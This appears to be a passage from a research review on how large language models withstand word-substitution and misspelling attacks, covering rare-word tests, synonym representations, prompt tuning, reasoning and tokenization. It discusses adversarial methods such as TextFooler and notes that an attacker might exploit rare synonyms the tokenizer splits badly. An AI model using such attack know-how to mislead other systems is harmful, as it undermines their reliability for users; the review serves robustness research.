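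Unfamiliar word combinations also did little harm. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points as the share of word pairs absent from the corpus rose from 17.7% to 86.3%. Measured from the original BLiMP, the fall is 3.7 points, but 2.2 of those points separate the original from the new common-word version, so they probably come from how White and Arase generated the sentences. Successful attacks on small classifiers nearly always break up common word pairs, but doing that alone seems to affect large models much less.

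Larger models were not consistently more robust. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than the 8B version (1.4 points against 1.9), but Qwen2.5-72B lost more than the 7B version (1.6 against 0.6), and the larger Gemma 4 model also lost more than the smaller one. Models in one family usually share much of their training text, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if exposure to words matters more than size.

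### Where the answer depends on the word

The average loss is small, but some losses are large. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, which is closer to how people use them. With this method, accuracy on one test of passives fell by 15.1 points from 91.4%. That test requires knowing that "lug" can take an object and "loll" can't. Accuracy fell by 17.9 points on a test where the answer can depend on the gender of a noun such as "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun. Models did much better on tests of agreement because the word endings reveal the answer, and on one of these tests accuracy rose by 5 points.

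Asking outright also produced bigger losses overall, between 1.6 and 4.5 points for six of the base models. (The seventh was close to guessing even with common words.)

A sentiment word is more like the verb in the passive test than like an agreement ending, because a model can't tell from the form of a word like "odoriferous" whether it is praise. The average loss of 1.5 points therefore probably understates the risk when an attack replaces the word that determines the answer.

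People struggle with such words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the tests, including eight on which the models had declined. The table covers those eight, and its figures for the models are averages over six base and three instruction-tuned models, which were asked directly.

| | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| People, correct when they made a choice | 97.7% | 87.7% |
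| People, could not decide | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| Models, all pairs | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Models, pairs on which at least two people chose the intended answer | 92.6% | 88.4% |

Keeping only the pairs that people supported reduced the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2, so faulty or ambiguous sentences explain only part of it.

The first row makes people look better than they were, because they could decline to answer and the models couldn't. By a rough calculation, if people had guessed on every undecided pair, their accuracy would have fallen from about 90% to 75%, a steeper fall than the models'. White and Arase describe the exercise as an audit of their test sentences, not a measurement of how rarity affects people, and the sentences in the two bands weren't matched. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that rare words reduce large models' accuracy more than people's.

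### Small models and small training sets

Much smaller models do far worse. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, half of them trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Its test of meaning swaps equally common words between two sentences, so that "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model should give the sensible versions higher probability. Two other tests swap inflected forms, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break grammatical agreement.

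| Fall in accuracy from the most common words to the rarest | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Inflected forms | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Rarity again did the most damage where the model had to know the particular word, and the least where endings gave the answer.

Part of the contrast with FreqBLiMP comes from how often a model sees a "rare" word in training. The median word in FreqBLiMP's rarest band occurs about once in 14 million words. A training text of 100 million words would contain it about seven times, but a trillion words would contain it about 70,000 times. With that many examples, a model's estimate of what the word implies should no longer be noisy, unlike the weights that a small classifier learns from a handful of occurrences.

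Algayres and colleagues also found that words occurring equally often in both training sets were easier for the models trained on the larger set, which had 100 million words. This is probably because a model can learn more about a new word from a sentence when it has already learned the words around it. Placing one training sentence containing the tested word before the test sentence raised accuracy on the meaning test by about five points for the rarest words but lowered it for common ones.

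These results support the exposure explanation, but the two studies are not a controlled comparison. They differ in model size, training text and tests, and FreqBLiMP has nothing as demanding as the swap of "cat" and "boat". Architecture also matters. Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst on the meaning test was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common.

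### Synonyms inside the model

Synonyms look alike inside large models only up to a point, though they should look alike if context-dependent representations protect these models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, recorded neuron activity in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Some sentence pairs used one word in two senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, and others used two synonyms in the same sense. In all nine models, activity was more similar when the sentences shared a word form than when they shared a meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for two synonyms.

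They measure the size of this gap with the ratio

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense),

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. R is above zero whenever word form counts for more than meaning. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the influence of the word form weakens with depth but doesn't disappear.

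Larger models seem to hold clearer information about which words are synonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state how two words are related. Averaged over the layers, the classifiers recognised synonyms 46% of the time in Pythia-70M, 50% in GPT-2 and 72% in Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing among the five possible answers would score about 20%. For antonyms, the figures were 65%, 68% and 91%. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training data.

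Choosing the right sense of a word is another part of the explanation. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a word's internal state in two contexts, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" with a deposit, in three models with up to 32 billion parameters. The two states differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, but the models' predictions of the next word differed most at the end. When Scott and colleagues copied a late-layer state from one sentence into the other, the prediction changed to match. The late layers therefore carry the sense, even though a similarity score partly hides it.

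Similar internal states can lead to different answers, so presumably dissimilar states can lead to the same answer. Low similarity between a model's internal states for "recommend" and "commend" therefore doesn't prove that swapping the words will change a verdict. The study also doesn't show how reliably models choose the right sense, because it kept only word pairs for which the predictions already differed.

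Large models also represent sentences similarly when they share most of their words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used most of the same words but meant something else. At every depth, some of the misleading sentences were closer to the original than the paraphrase was. The problem eased in the later layers, and more so in models trained to follow instructions. An attack that swaps two words leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so this bias might help a model resist a valid swap, but it might equally make the model miss a real change in meaning, such as from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

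The claim that rich representations cause the resistance is thus still an inference. FreqBLiMP measured answers without examining the models' internal states, and the studies of internal states didn't run substitution attacks. The copying method could connect these two lines of research. If a model fails after an attack changes "recommend" to "commend", a researcher could copy in the internal state for "recommend". If this usually restored the right answer, the fault would lie in how the model represents the synonym.

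### The same model, fine-tuned in two ways

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, trained RoBERTa for the same tasks in two ways. The standard way adds new output layers with random initial weights. The other adds a prompt with a gap, such as "This movie is ...", and trains the model to fill it with a word that stands for the right label. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, and AG-News.

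| Training | BoolQ | AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| New output layers | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| One new output layer fewer | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| One prompt | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Four prompts, averaged | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| New output layers, no pretraining | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| One prompt, no pretraining | 11.7% | 12.2% |

The prompted version resisted better, but on BoolQ nearly half the gain came from averaging four prompts. A single prompt did no better on BoolQ than removing one of the new layers, so the random weights in those layers seem to make the model easier to attack. This fits the earlier result for the smallest OPT model, which also became easier to attack when researchers gave it a new output layer. The advantage of prompting disappeared without pretraining. It didn't depend on sensible label words, since "jack" and "john" worked almost as well on BoolQ.

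Some successful attacks may have changed the correct answer. In a test by Raman and colleagues, graduate students answered 85% of the original BoolQ items correctly and 74% of the altered ones.

The experiment doesn't test whether prompted models avoid relying on a dataset's surface cues, because both versions were trained on the whole dataset and could learn the same cues. Testing this would require attacking one large model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompt and candidate words. Until someone does this, the third explanation is reasonable but largely untested.

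A prompt alone doesn't make a model safe. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five prompted models on eight datasets designed to mislead them. Adding written explanations to the examples in the prompt improved the results by more than 6%.

### Does reasoning help a model recover?

The most direct comparison of a model with reasoning on and off uses misspellings, not synonyms, and accuracy fell more with reasoning on. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on four sets of questions with a typing error in 10% of the words. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on.

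The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is thin. Each set had only 100 questions, and most of the difference comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text. The loss on HellaSwag was 23 points with reasoning and 6 without, while the average loss on the other three sets was 12 points with reasoning and about 10 without.

Another of their experiments shows why the size of an accuracy drop can be misleading. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 42% of the original GSM8K problems and 40% of those with swapped letters. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 90% and 70%. The drop grew from 2 to 20 percentage points, but accuracy on the altered problems rose by 30 points.

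Misspellings also differ from synonyms in how they are tokenized. A common word is usually one token, but a misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments. Supplying the original tokens fully restored the lost accuracy, so the reasoning itself was intact. When Zhu and colleagues instead replaced words with others that sound the same, the words stayed whole and Llama-3.3-70B scored about as well as before. A familiar synonym also stays whole, so it should disrupt a reasoning model less than a typing error does.

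Whether a model can recover from an error depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about the original. Among maths problems that the models had solved in their original form, 77% failed when an error changed a number and 33% when it changed something else. A number usually appears only once, and the surrounding text doesn't reveal what it was, so the model can't recover it by reasoning.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps models resist rewording that keeps the meaning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models with reasoning on and off. In either mode, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten moral scenarios. With so few scenarios and so little room to improve, these results can't show whether reasoning helps.

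### Technical terms

Technical terms are vulnerable in two ways. The meaning may belong to the whole phrase, as with "Hierarchy of needs", so representing each word well isn't enough. The term may also contain rare words that the model has to assemble from several tokens.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this assembly as a core process in large language models, which combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word as the text passes through their layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama-2-7B normally handles as one token to study how the process fails. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next word hardly changed. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Among the 20% of splits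 that the model reassembled best, its top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the worst 20%.

The model can thus fail entirely to recognize a correctly spelled word. An attacker who searches a large candidate set might find rare synonyms that the tokenizer splits badly. Large models would then have this weakness in place of the noisy weights of small classifiers. Nobody seems to have checked whether such words are especially common in successful attacks. Busigin and Pinter's experiment excludes rare words that are always split, because they needed the intact word for comparison.

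### Memorised wording

Rewording can also reveal that a model has memorised test questions. Kostić and colleagues suggest that a top-scoring model might just be the best at fitting a benchmark's particular language. Their figures give this little support, because the strongest models didn't lose a larger share of their above-chance score than weaker ones did.

*EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, offers a better check. A language model reworded 450 problems but left every number, unit, symbol and formula unchanged. The researchers compared the change in score with the variation from answering the same problems repeatedly. The change exceeded that variation for Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-20b, but not for Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Dependence on exact wording seems to differ between models, and larger size doesn't prevent it.

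Such a test can't detect a memorised solution method, because the structure of the problem stays the same. It also can't distinguish memorised wording from a general sensitivity to wording. To separate the two, a tester could reword both old public questions and new ones written after the model's training. Memorisation should lower scores mainly on the old ones.

### Languages with less training data

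If resistance comes from exposure to words in training, it should be weaker in languages with less text. A word that occurs once in 14 million words appears about 70,000 times in a trillion words of English, but only about 70 times in a billion words of a smaller language. The LongTail-Swap results suggest that the model will also have learned less about the words around it, which should weaken resistance further.

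*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that models assemble words from their pieces in a similar way in languages ranging from English to Gujarati. How often this process fails in Gujarati, and whether an attacker could exploit the failures, are open questions.

Reasoning may also help less outside English. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) tested several models in English and Chinese with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy much more in English than in Chinese, where one model did slightly worse. Chinese has plenty of training text, so the amount of data can't be the whole reason.

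Llama-3.3-70B fell from 94% to 64% on Chinese primary-school maths when Zhu and colleagues simulated typing errors by replacing characters with their neighbours in the Unicode table. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a replacement can turn one word into an unrelated one, so a human reader might have lost the meaning as well. FreqBLiMP and LongTail-Swap tested only English, and a version of either in a language such as Gujarati or Ukrainian would test the prediction much better.
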